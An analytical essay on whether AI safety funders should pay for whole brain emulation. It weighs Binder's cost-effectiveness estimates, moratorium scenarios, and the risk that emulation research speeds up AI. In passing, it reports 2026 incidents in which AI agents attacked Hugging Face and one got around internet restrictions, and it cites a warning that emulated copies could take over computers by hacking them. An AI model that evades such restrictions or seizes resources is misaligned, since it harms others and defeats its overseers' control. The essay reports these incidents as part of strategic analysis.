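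The value of the bet depends on how likely mainstream research is to fail, how likely emulation is to arrive in time if it does, and how much a grant improves the odds that emulation then prevents a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 per cent chance that mainstream research fails, and that AGI comes late enough for emulation to help in a tenth of those cases. If a $100 million programme improved the odds of preventing a catastrophe by one percentage point when emulation arrived in time, it would reduce existential risk by 0.03 percentage points, or 30 basis points per billion dollars (bp/bn). If emulation could arrive in time in only a hundredth of the cases where mainstream research fails, the figure would fall to 3 bp/bn.

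Timing also makes emulation an imperfect hedge. If mainstream research fails because AGI arrives too soon, emulation will almost certainly be too late as well. It is a better hedge if alignment is extremely hard but AGI is slow to arrive, or if a moratorium delays AGI. When Foresight Institute organised the workshop, it thought emulation could reduce the risk from AGI only if AGI was not imminent, a concerted effort could make emulation arrive much sooner, and that effort did not create new dangers.

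An early form of the hedging argument compared what happens when each kind of project goes wrong. If developers build a single powerful AI and are mistaken about its values, there may be nobody left who can correct it. If they emulate a thousand different people and a few turn out to be dangerous, the others may be able to restrain them. But this works only if the emulations remain roughly equal in power. Salamon warned that copies of one person might take over the available computers by hacking them or earning enough to buy them.

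A group at the workshop suggested a more formal way to manage such a portfolio. The group was choosing among projects that use brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain to a computer, to make AI safer, and it compared the choice to a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A standard strategy is to score each machine by its average payout so far, plus a bonus that is larger for machines the gambler has seldom tried, then play the one with the highest score. The gambler tries everything at first and gradually concentrates on the machines with the best payouts.

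A safety funder using this strategy would give emulation a large bonus because funders have hardly tried it. But the strategy works best when results come quickly. The group expected its experiments to cost less than $1 million each and the first round to take under six months. A full emulation programme would take decades, so a funder would learn little from it in time to change course.

Funders could get quicker results by paying for an early test. Another group at the workshop proposed to find the simplest set of living neurons that can store a memory, emulate it, and check that the memory survived. The group estimated the cost at $550,000 with a partner laboratory, or nearly $1 million plus building costs without one, and thought it might have a proof of concept within a year. Foresight gave it $2,000 to write a full specification. A failed test would give funders a reason to save their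 money, though a successful one would not show that human emulation was close. The test seems worth funding because a modest grant could settle a question that much larger grants depend on.

80,000 Hours takes a cautious position between the advocates and their critics. It rates work on emulation as "sometimes recommended", meaning it would like more people to do this work but thinks they might do more good on its top priorities. It is reasonably confident that research on how to govern emulation could be important, but not that speeding up the technology would be good overall.

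One advantage of emulation is that society would probably have time to prepare, since researchers are very likely to emulate a worm before a person. However, emulation might not remove the danger from other AI. Developers could still build something more capable, and humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Emulations might also be sentient, which would raise further problems.

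80,000 Hours thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if the risk from other forms of AI is high and the research makes it substantially more likely that emulation comes first. It also thinks it may be extremely valuable to work out whether anyone should pursue emulation at all, and says in its profile that it knows of nobody studying this full time. A safety funder could pay a few people to study the question without taking a view on emulation itself, and for much less than a laboratory programme would cost.

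## The case that emulation buys too little safety per dollar

Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimates in his memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives would reduce existential risk by 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. He concludes that spending on this scale is probably not cost-effective, but thinks a $10 million grant might be.

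### The memo's standing

Binder's memo is the closest thing in the public record to an explanation from inside a large safety funder, but it is a personal post. Coefficient Giving lists him as a senior research analyst on its biosecurity and pandemic preparedness team, which does not make the funder's AI safety grants. In his profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he says he also thinks about whether AI could enable other dangerous technologies. He posted the memo under the username djbinder, which he also uses on the Effective Altruism Forum, and he does not present its conclusions as his employer's.

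Binder worked on the memo with Claude Opus 4.6. He says the ideas are all his and that he edited the main text extensively, but that Claude wrote most of the appendices. He also used Claude for rough calculations. The cost-effectiveness estimate is in the main text. Its arithmetic is sound and short enough to check by hand, but the inputs are harder to check because most are Binder's guesses.

Binder explained his use of AI after a commenter, Seth Herd, warned him that readers tend to dismiss AI-assisted posts that don't explain it. Herd called the memo correct and important, agreed that emulation is a bad investment of time or money, and said almost nobody was reading the memo. Because they discussed how Binder had written the memo and not his numbers, Herd's agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

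### Why the estimate depends on a moratorium

Binder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which he thinks is too soon for human emulation to come first. Even with AGI's help, he thinks an emulation would take at least six months to build and could easily take more than a year. It would cost far more to run than other AI, and he doubts it would be more trustworthy. If companies kept improving AI in the meantime, he does not see how emulations could matter.

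He therefore bases his estimate on the scenario he considers most favourable to emulation. In it, AGI exists, governments recognise that going further is dangerous, and they agree on a global moratorium. Researchers use the AI they already have to build emulations, and the emulated people make the world safer in some way that nothing cheaper could. If the moratorium collapses before the emulations are ready, they come too late to do this. A grant made today would therefore help only if it moved the first emulations from just after the collapse to just before it.

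### How much time $100 million would save

Binder thinks that research done before AGI would save little time afterwards. He expects functionalization to be the slowest step, and thinks researchers can't do much of it in advance because it needs AI that is close to AGI. They can build microscopes and scan mouse brains earlier, but he thinks they could also do this during functionalization, so starting early would not mean finishing much sooner. He also expects AI to supersede most of the ideas people worked out before it arrived. Even a finished mouse connectome might lack a protein label that the model turned out to need.

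To estimate the effect of a grant, he first guesses how many months the whole field would save through its work before AGI. He then assigns $100 million a share of those months equal to its share of the spending.

| Years until AGI | Spending on emulation before AGI | Share due to a $100 million grant | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
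| 5 | $250 million | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 15% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3% | 3 | 0.1 |

The percentages imply that the grant is added to the spending in the second column, since a $100 million grant on top of $100 million in spending is half the total.

The last column stays nearly flat because two effects offset each other. If AGI is further away, the field has longer to produce something useful, so its work saves more months. But other funders also spend more in that time, so the grant accounts for less of the saving. The effects roughly cancel when AGI is three to ten years away. At 20 years the second effect is stronger, and the grant saves only 0.1 months. Binder uses the highest figure in the column, 0.3 months or about nine days, for the rest of his calculation.

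That choice favours emulation, and so does the first row, where Binder credits $100 million with a quarter of a month when AGI is three years away. Elsewhere in the memo, he expects even a billion-dollar investment to have basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away, because new laboratories take years to hire and train people. Dividing the credit by share of spending may also overstate the grant's counterfactual effect, because it gives the average effect. If other funders would pay for the best projects anyway, the extra $100 million would go to weaker ones.

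In another respect, he may be too pessimistic. His schedule includes tests on mice, which can't begin until functionalization has produced results and must succeed before anyone scans a human. A failed test would add weeks or months. If researchers had already learned from years of mouse work which labels and resolution they needed, they might avoid a failure or two. The field's work could then save more than the one or two months he allows for the case where AGI is five or ten years away.

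### What nine days are worth

The value of arriving sooner depends on how stable the moratorium is. Binder assumes that it has the same chance, h, of collapsing each month, and that emulations take T months to build. The chance that it lasts T months is then exp(−hT). If a grant brings emulations forward by D months, it makes a difference only if the collapse falls within those D months. For a small D, the chance of this is about:

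chance that the time saved matters ≈ h × D × exp(−hT)

When h is very low, the moratorium will almost certainly last until the emulations are ready, so there is no need to hurry. When h is very high, it will almost certainly collapse long before they are ready, and a few days make no difference. The grant is worth most when h = 1/T, which means that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the emulations take to build. The chance is then D/(eT), where e is about 2.718. Binder takes T to be 12 months and D to be 0.3 months:

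0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

He thinks the timing is unlikely to be this convenient and uses 0.3% instead. If T is 12 months, his figure looks a little low. By his formula, an average moratorium length anywhere between about four months and seven years gives a chance above 0.3%, and two years gives almost 0.8%. But T may well be longer. His summary suggests that emulation could arrive several years after AGI but probably not several months after it. If emulations took three years to build, the chance would be at most 0.3%, unless the grant also saved more time.

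### The score

Binder then estimates how likely it is that the world is one in which any of this matters. He gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people offer a safety benefit that nobody could get more cheaply. If they are useful, he gives a 10% chance that the geopolitical situation permits a moratorium. Finally, he assumes that getting emulations before the moratorium collapses would lower existential risk by 1,000 basis points, or ten percentage points, which he considers generous. For $100 million this gives:

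fall in risk = 0.3% × 10% × 10% × 1,000 basis points = 0.03 basis points

score = 0.03 basis points ÷ $0.1 billion = 0.3 bp/bn

In other words, the grant has about a one in 33,000 chance of being the reason that emulations arrive in time to help. He repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger grant:

| Grant | Months saved | Score (bp/bn) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| $100 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
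| $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The scores fall because Binder assumes steeply diminishing returns. The first $10 million saves as much time as the next $90 million, which on its own would score only about 0.17 bp/bn. A funder who accepted these numbers might give only the first $10 million.

But Binder does not explain why $10 million would save 0.15 months. By the method he used for $100 million, and assuming AGI is five years away, the smaller grant would be about 4% of the spending and would save about 0.04 months. Its score would then be about 0.4 bp/bn, hardly better than the larger grant's. He may think the first few projects would be unusually valuable, which is plausible in a field with so little money, but he does not name any. The case for a small grant therefore depends on finding a project that would save much more time than its share of spending suggests.

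Binder says a $10 million grant could be above the bar and that $1 billion looks well below it, but he never says what the bar is, and his first footnote only defines the unit. Since he doubts that $100 million is worth spending, his bar is probably between 0.3 and 1.5 bp/bn.

Other people's figures do not settle the matter. An informal proposal for a new existential risk fund suggested paying $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, or 1–10 bp/bn, but its author called those numbers off-the-cuff. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy once estimated that saving the world would cost about $200 trillion, by paying for research to speed up the response to new pathogens. That is only 0.05 bp/bn, which even Binder's $1 billion grant would just meet, but Cotra meant it as a conservative estimate of what the funder's money could achieve.

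There is no agreed method for choosing between such figures. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review that SoGive commissioned, rejects randomised trials and natural experiments as ways to set a threshold. It gives only a "maybe" to estimating risk reductions directly, as Binder does, and to comparing projects with one another.

### Changing one input at a time

A bar of 1 bp/bn is a reasonable test of Binder's verdicts because it falls within the range they imply. The $100 million grant would have to score about 3.3 times as high to reach that bar, while the $10 million grant would fall below it if its score dropped by more than a third. The table shows how much each input would have to change if the others stayed the same.

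| Input | Binder's figure | $100 million reaches the bar at | $10 million falls to the bar at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months saved | 0.3 for $100 million, 0.15 for $10 million | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the time saved matters | 0.3% for $100 million, 0.15% for $10 million | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| Chance that emulations are useful | 10% | 33% | 6.7% |
| Chance of a moratorium | 10% | 33% | 6.7% |
| Risk at stake | 1,000 basis points | 3,300 basis points | 670 basis points |

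No moratorium length is enough by itself to justify the $100 million grant, because even the best possible timing gives a 0.9% chance and the grant needs 1%. With that timing, the grant would meet a slightly lower bar.

A higher estimate of the chance that emulations are useful could reverse the conclusion. Binder puts it at 10% because he doubts whether copied people would be trustworthy and whether they could do anything that living people with AI tools could not. Someone who shares Salamon's view that humanity would probably be safer if emulation came first might well put it at a third or higher.

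A different estimate of the risk at stake could also reverse the conclusion, but only for someone very pessimistic about AI and very optimistic about emulation. They would have to believe that having emulations first would cut existential risk after the moratorium collapsed by at least 33 percentage points.

The time saved is harder to judge. To save a month, $100 million would have to achieve as much as Binder expects from the entire field if AGI is five years away. That seems unlikely if the money supports the field generally, but more plausible if it funds a programme aimed at whatever would delay researchers most after AGI, provided anyone could identify this in advance.

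Smaller changes to several inputs would also be enough. Doubling both the chance that emulations are useful and the time saved would raise the score for $100 million to 1.2 bp/bn. Halving both would lower the score for $10 million to about 0.4. Nobody has good evidence for any of these inputs to within a factor of two, so the verdict on $10 million is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The verdict on $100 million is somewhat more reliable, and the verdict on $1 billion is more reliable still, because its score would have to rise twentyfold to change the verdict.

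The calculation is more useful for showing where people disagree. In the earlier illustration of the portfolio argument, a $100 million programme scored 30 bp/bn, a hundred times Binder's estimate for the same sum. Only a factor of three comes from the probability that emulation gets a chance to help, which was 3% in the illustration and is 1% in Binder's estimate. The remaining factor of about 33 comes from how much the grant would then lower the risk, which was a full percentage point in the illustration and is 0.03 points for Binder's nine days. An advocate answering Binder would do better to show that a grant could save years than to argue that emulations would be trustworthy.

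### How likely is a moratorium?

Events in 2026 are mixed evidence on Binder's 10% chance of a moratorium. Companies have stopped some of their work when their systems became dangerous. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped other training of its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training environments.

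Some heads of these companies have also called for slower development. Dario Amodei, who had suggested the first gift to Boyden's group as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, proposed industry coordination and global cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him on the need to pace development, according to the ANI news report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

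The US government has refused to go along with this. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). On the same day, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Any global moratorium would need both the United States and China, which have at least agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

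None of these pauses resembles the moratorium in Binder's calculation, because each company stopped only its own work and could start again when it chose. And if a moratorium lasted only a month on average, $100 million would have less than a one in 500,000 chance of making a difference under his formula. Emulation would have a realistic chance only if governments enforced a halt across borders for something like a year or more.

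On this evidence, 10% seems defensible and perhaps slightly generous. The 33% needed to make $100 million worth spending would be hard to justify, while a reasonable person could easily choose 6.7%, the point at which $10 million stops being worthwhile. The American refusal doesn't settle the matter, because Binder's moratorium would begin only after AGI, possibly under a different president and after a worse accident than any so far. The pauses suggest that such an accident could change the minds of people who now oppose a halt.

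Governments might also impose a moratorium before AGI, a case Binder does not model. Researchers would then lack the AI he expects to do most of the work on functionalization, and emulation might take decades. But a grant could also save much more time. Suppose emulation took 20 years and $100 million brought it forward by one year. With the best possible timing, the chance that the year mattered would be about 1.8%, and the score would be about 1.8 bp/bn if Binder's other figures stayed the same. They probably would not, because a halt lasting around 20 years is much less likely than one lasting around 12 months. If the longer halt had a probability of 2% instead of 10%, the score would be about 0.4 bp/bn, close to Binder's own result, so an early moratorium deserves as much attention as a late one.

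### What the estimate leaves out

Binder considers only the period in which people develop AGI and superintelligence. He sets aside possible later uses of emulations, such as taking part in a long period of reflection on what humanity should do with its future. Those uses could be valuable, but they give safety funders little reason to pay for emulation now. If humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, it can develop emulation afterwards, with better tools and less hurry.

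He also leaves out the moral status of emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development has to avoid both unaligned AI systems and the mistreatment of systems that merit moral consideration. An emulated person would be an obvious candidate for such consideration. Emulation attracts safety researchers partly because they could test a copy in many situations and delete it if it behaves badly, but doing so might then be a serious wrong. A score in bp/bn doesn't count such wrongs, so it probably makes emulation look better than it should to a funder who cares about the welfare of digital minds.

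The omitted case most likely to favour emulation is late AGI. Binder's table stops at 20 years, and if AGI took longer than that, emulation might arrive first and would not need a moratorium to be useful. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, argues for preparing for this possibility. He starts from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI is unusually likely this decade because companies are increasing their computing power at a rate they can't sustain. If AGI does not arrive before this growth slows, it may take much longer, and emulation would have time to catch up.

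Even a small chance of late AGI could change Binder's result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI is more than 20 years away, and keep his 10% chance that emulations are useful and his 1,000 basis points at stake. If $100 million raised the chance of emulation arriving before a late AGI by 0.3 percentage points, it would add as much value as his entire estimate. A 0.7-point increase would bring the total to 1 bp/bn. It is uncertain whether a grant could achieve this, but it is not obviously harder than saving nine days during a moratorium that may never happen.

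Binder also subtracts nothing for the possibility that emulation research would hasten AGI, because he thinks $100 million would bring it forward by only about a day, which he considers negligible.

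## The case that emulation research speeds up dangerous AI

What scientists learn about the brain while trying to emulate it may help AI developers build more capable systems long before anyone finishes an emulation. If this effect were large, a grant meant to reduce the risk from AI would increase it. Binder thinks the effect would be tiny, but some people who worry about AI consider the risk of speeding it up a strong reason not to fund emulation.

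### How the worry developed

People who studied AI risk were mostly hopeful about emulation at first. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* describes an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer.

In reply to an online post that proposed pursuing emulation as a hedge, one commenter wrote that staff at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed it would probably be better for emulation to come before other AI. The commenter added that it was much less clear whether speeding up emulation was the best use of extra effort. One reason, which the commenter credited to DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, was that the scanning and neuroscience needed for emulation might make powerful AI possible well before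 emulation itself. Money for scanning would then mainly bring AI forward and push it towards neuromorphic designs, which borrow the brain's algorithms without copying any particular brain.

Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit tentatively concluded that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the workshop's report, quotes the report's conclusion. The participants thought that work on emulation would, if anything, make superintelligence arrive sooner, and that an earlier arrival would probably worsen humanity's chances. This effect on timing was their tiebreaker. They also acknowledged many shortcomings in how the workshop had gathered opinions.

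The participants gave humanity only about a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch came first, and they were not recommending ordinary AI research as an alternative to emulation. The case against speeding up emulation applies at least as strongly to speeding up AI directly. One commenter suspected that emulation might even offer more safe research topics than the mathematical theory of AI, because some emulation work would contribute little to neuromorphic AI.

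Another commenter doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first. Researchers will be able to simulate neurons before they can simulate a brain, but a good model of a neuron might be no closer to a working AI than a transistor is. Someone replied that evolution has already shaped neurons to produce intelligence, that the brain shows how to connect them, and that some parts of it are simple enough to simulate early. The reply is convincing for circuits that work largely on their own, such as the one a fly uses for feeding, but less so for general reasoning, which may need many parts of the brain to work together.

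Nick Bostrom co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for emulation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he later argued that people who try to build emulations may get neuromorphic AI instead, and that this would probably be bad. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he wrote that emulation efforts would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI first. Later they might produce a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and only after that a faithful copy of a person.

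In a comparison of the three main routes to AGI, Daniel Eth notes that Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was less safe than either emulation or AI built from the ground up. Neuromorphic AI would be messier than AI built from the ground up, and unlike an emulation, it would not inherit a particular person's values. So a failed attempt at emulation, which many people considered the safest route, could lead to neuromorphic AI instead.

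He did not rule out promoting emulation. According to the reading group's summary, he thought it makes more sense for someone who doubts that people will learn to control AI by other means, is not very worried about neuromorphic AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The timing matters because, if AI is likely to arrive decades earlier, extra money for emulation can't change the order, but the spillover could still do harm.

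### Why partial success might be worse than failure

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the worry into an objection to almost the whole field. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. A complete emulation would be very useful, because an emulated person could improve their own mind and then help to prevent a catastrophe.
2. Researchers will learn to emulate parts of the brain long before they can emulate a whole person.
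3. If those parts include what makes human brains powerful, AI developers will take them and use machine learning to turn them into more capable AI.
4. More capable AI, arriving sooner, makes human extinction more likely.
5. Emulation research therefore does harm until it succeeds completely, and most research programmes that make progress will stop short of that.

The post suggests that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems in brain emulation would be quite bad, though the percentages are only illustrative. This differs from the usual complaint that emulation is too hard, because it implies that a programme that got halfway would be worse than one that achieved nothing and only wasted money.

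The second premise is hard to dispute. A partial emulation, in the author's sense, could be an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, with no ability to speak or think, provided it captured something that helps make brains powerful. Parts of the brain differ greatly in how easily researchers can reach them, how fast they change and how much computing power is needed to model them, so it would be surprising if scientists solved all of these problems at the same time. There is already a gap between models of firing and models of learning.

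The third premise is more doubtful. The author imagines a team that emulates a mouse brain as what it considers a harmless test on the way to a human one. Somebody else could then take the emulated cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of its learning, make it far larger and train it, producing a system that is no longer a mouse brain.

The author also has a more general reason to expect trouble. Advocates want emulations to do something important that existing AI can't. If emulations can do it, part of that ability will exist on a computer, where other people can copy it, before the project is finished. The argument is weaker if that ability depends on many parts of the brain at once and appears only near the end. The dangerous period would then be shorter, though a nearly finished emulation would still be worth stealing.

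Emulation researchers might try to avoid the danger, but the author finds none of their options promising. They could copy a brain without understanding it, but every practical plan relies on some understanding to reduce the amount of detail. They could work in secret, but a project this large would need many people for many years, and some would leave and take their knowledge with them. Even news that a method worked could prompt others to look for it.

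They could also leave out learning and emulate only the brain's fast electrical activity. The author accepts that this might keep developers from getting the most dangerous algorithms. But the result would behave like a person for perhaps a minute, and the author expects it to be about as useful as existing language models. Dalrymple expected his emulations to be unable to learn, which makes his proposal one of the less useful plans but may also make it one of the safer ones.

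Finally, the author thinks matters would be worse if researchers used machine learning to fill the gaps in their data. It is easier to train a model to be useful than to be human, so the trained parts may add ability without adding human values. The result might match a person for 30 seconds, then behave less like them as its artificial learning rules took over. The researchers would also have shown AI companies how to combine brain data with machine learning. This objection also applies to Dalrymple's plan, which uses an AI model to work out the rules for each neuron.

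Some kinds of emulation research may be safer than others. One commenter expected the first partial emulations to come from large AI models trained on recordings of brain activity. The author replied that working from a detailed map of neurons would be somewhat safer and more likely to reproduce even 30 seconds of a person's behaviour. This distinction is useful to funders because both kinds of project could be described as brain emulation.

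Another commenter argued that spillover hardly matters because AI companies are improving their systems rapidly without help from neuroscience. If governments ban that work, the commenter said, emulation will be the safest thing left to fund. The author answered that emulation research is AGI research, so during a ban it would keep producing the kind of algorithm the ban was meant to keep people from getting.

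Spillover into AI is a serious problem for advocates because it would be most harmful during a moratorium, which is when Binder thinks emulation has its best chance of being useful. While companies are free to build whatever they can, an idea from neuroscience is one more source of progress among many, but if governments had stopped the others, the same idea could cause the moratorium to collapse.

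The same commenter pointed out that developers can inspect every number inside a language model and still don't have a theory of how it thinks. A complete copy of a brain might be just as hard to learn from. This is a good reply to the fear that scanning will reveal how intelligence works. But developers could still enlarge or retrain a partial emulation without understanding it, much as they do with language models.

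Some companies appear to want the brain's algorithms. According to the post, Flourish has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists has described collecting data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". The post adds that another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. This makes the third premise more plausible, since both groups would probably use any helpful result that emulation researchers published. But it also makes a safety funder's grant less important, because $5 million would be about half of one per cent of the two groups' combined funding. The author concedes that if either group finds the dangerous algorithms first, an emulation project will have little left to reveal.

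The argument is strongest against a well-funded attempt to build a human emulation and weaker against small grants for tools or data. The author describes the opinions as mostly recent, disclaims expertise in neuroscience, and has not searched hard for a plan that would avoid the problem. The post defines emulation research as work that helps people run the brain algorithms behind human intelligence on a computer, so it would naturally interest AI developers. The author is much less sure whether a particular microscope or brain map fits that definition.

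### Byrnes's case for brain maps

Steven Byrnes, who studies how neuroscience bears on AI safety, agrees that a project to build human emulations would probably do harm. But he is enthusiastic about connectomics, and thinks some brain maps would help people make AI safe without making it much more capable.

His case is that some brain regions, including the cortex and the cerebellum, run large learning algorithms, while others, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, supply the drives that steer this learning, such as hunger, fear and the desire for company. On this theory, an AI built like a cortex might be very capable, but it would not care about people unless its designers also gave it something like human social drives. Byrnes therefore wants scientists to understand the drives first and the learning algorithms much later. He thinks they are doing the opposite, because almost all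 the neuroscientists who are good at algorithms study the learning regions.

A map of the brain's wiring would help researchers understand its drives much more than how it learns. In the cortex, the wiring mostly reflects what an animal has already learned. Researchers can infer little from it about how the animal learned, just as they can infer little about how a language model was trained from its finished settings. Scientists also already have tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of it, and records of which genes are active in each type of cell. Byrnes doubts that a map of the whole brain would add much to this.

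The hypothalamus and brainstem are different because they contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function. Researchers have studied the groups that control hunger because of their relevance to obesity, but they have neglected many others. Byrnes estimates that laboratories characterise about ten more groups each year. At that rate, finishing would take hundreds of years. A map could show which groups were worth studying first, though it would not identify the cells responsible for compassion. Byrnes would prefer a human map because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

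Byrnes is not very worried that somebody will run a brain map as a powerful AI without understanding it. He compares this to simulating a computer chip one transistor at a time, which he says is so slow that the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed. Developers would need to understand the algorithm to know which details they could leave out. He therefore doubts that emulation can come before other AGI. By the time scientists understood the brain well enough to emulate a person, they could build an AI that used the same algorithms, and someone would probably do that first. Having a human connectome ready might narrow the gap, and he would like people to have the option of emulation, but that is not his main reason for wanting a connectome.

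Byrnes's case has two weaknesses. First, knowledge of human drives would be most useful if AGI worked like a brain. When he first made the argument in 2023, he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. If developers reach AGI by improving present systems, it is less clear how they would use a map of the hypothalamus. Second, the work is slow. He has more recently suggested that a basic human connectome might be ready around 2040, or after 2050 if money is short, and scientists would then need years to interpret it. He thinks AGI is somewhat more likely than not to arrive within 20 years, so the map could easily come too late.

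### Can funders tell which projects are safe?

The post's author finds it slightly plausible that connectomics is beneficial, but thinks publishing a connectome would probably make it significantly easier for someone to build a partial emulation. Byrnes replied that such a person would need to understand the cortex, and that a connectome would add only a little to what scientists already know about it.

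This stems from a disagreement about strategy. The author mainly wants to delay AGI and thinks that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could together delay it a great deal. Byrnes also wants delay, but he considers a halt to basic AI research extremely unlikely, so he puts more weight on learning how to make AGI safe. As a rough illustration, the author said that cutting a 30-year pause to 28 years would not be worth an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving the problem within ten years. Byrnes would give up some time for real progress on safety, though he thinks the loss should be small.

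The author also argues that funders can't reliably tell which projects do enough good to justify speeding up AI. Many researchers have claimed that their work would speed up AI a little and make it much safer. The author thinks the results have been bad, and that grantmakers failed to foresee this and funded harmful research. Some of these projects may be good, but on this view a funder who can't tell which ones should fund something else. Even a funder who finds a proposal convincing should hesitate, because earlier funders were convinced too.

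Byrnes thinks this goes too far. He argues that past mistakes justify suspicion, but funders still have to examine each argument, just as people should not dismiss every warning of disaster because earlier ones were false. He also suggests asking whether developers must discover something before they can build AGI. If so, publishing it early may bring AGI closer, and someone would have discovered it in time anyway. If not, publishing it will not speed them up much, and it may never be discovered unless someone sets out to find it. Research on human drives passes this test, but research on how the cortex learns does not.

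The author replied that work which is safe because it avoids the core of intelligence will probably be useless for the same reason. That may be true of some projects, but being useless would not make them dangerous. A funder could use Byrnes's test without agreeing with him about connectomics. Under that test, the funder would favour mapping the hypothalamus over modelling learning in the cortex, although emulation needs both.

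The claim about grantmakers is hard to assess without a list of the grants that went wrong. If it is correct, it also counts against much of the machine learning research that safety funders already support, since understanding language models better can help people improve them. The author seems willing to accept this, and now thinks a well-known theoretical paper they co-wrote probably should not have been published. A safety funder that rejected emulation for this reason alone, but funded research on language models, would need to explain why it could judge the risk of one and not the other.

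### How much sooner would AI arrive?

How much weight to give the spillover argument depends on how far a grant would bring AGI forward. Binder's figure of about a day for $100 million comes from the memo's appendices and is the product of two factors:

time gained by AI developers = neuroscience's share of AI progress × the grant's share of a year's relevant neuroscience × 365 days

| | Low | Central | High |
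|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time gained | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The number of years until AGI cancels out. If AGI is further away, neuroscience has more time to contribute to it, but the grant is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done by then.

For the first factor, the memo looks at where the main ideas in deep learning came from. Neural networks began as a simplified picture of the brain, and neuroscience gets about 20 per cent of the credit on a generous count of the whole history. Its share is about 5 per cent for the past 15 years and almost nothing for the past five. Recent progress has come from advances such as better training data and better ways of adjusting a model during training, none of which drew on the study of brains.

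Even the best-known examples of neuroscience influencing AI are weaker than they look. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, are the strongest example, but they apply the same connection strengths at every point in an image, which real neurons do not do. Temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between successive predictions, came from behavioural psychology and mathematics. Neuroscientists found a similar signal in the brain's dopamine cells nearly a decade later. In that case AI helped to explain the brain, and the memo cites Gershman's 2024 argument that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

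The memo also compares the $100–200 billion the world spends each year on AI research and development with the $2–4 billion it spends on neuroscience that might bear on computation, about 2 per cent as much. If neuroscience contributed far more to AI than its share of spending suggests, companies would be making a huge mistake by not paying for more of it. This is weaker evidence than the history, because companies can use published neuroscience without funding it, so they might spend little on it even if it were valuable to them.

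The second factor depends on which research counts as relevant. The memo uses $1–2 billion a year here but up to $4 billion in its comparison with AI spending, and its main text puts all basic neuroscience at only about $0.5 billion. At $0.5 billion, $100 million would be a fifth of a year's spending, and the central estimate would rise to about two days. At $4 billion, the estimate would fall to about a quarter of a day. The inconsistency is careless but does not change the conclusion much.

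More importantly, the calculation treats emulation research as typical neuroscience. The post's author thinks it is much more dangerous, because its purpose is to get the brain's algorithms running on a computer. If a dollar spent on emulation did ten times as much for AI as a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience, the central estimate would be about eight days and the high one more than a month. The historical record can't rule this out. The author thinks neuroscience has given AI developers little so far because emulation is hard and has not progressed far. That is plausible, but it also means the author has no examples of the effect.

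### What if the brain holds a missing idea?

Progress may also come in jumps. Current AI methods might stall because they lack some basic idea that the brain uses, and neuroscientists might be the first to find it. One scenario in the memo has a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years. This averages one year per decade, or 10 per cent, which is the high figure in the table. The memo describes this figure as generous.

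But the average of four days comes from a small chance of losing five years. If relevant neuroscience costs $1 billion a year, a $100 million grant is 1 per cent of a decade's spending. Its share of the 20 per cent chance is 0.2 per cent, so the grant would have about a one in 500 chance of shortening humanity's preparation time by five years, and would otherwise not shorten it at all. A funder who thinks five years could decide whether humanity survives may reasonably care about such a chance.

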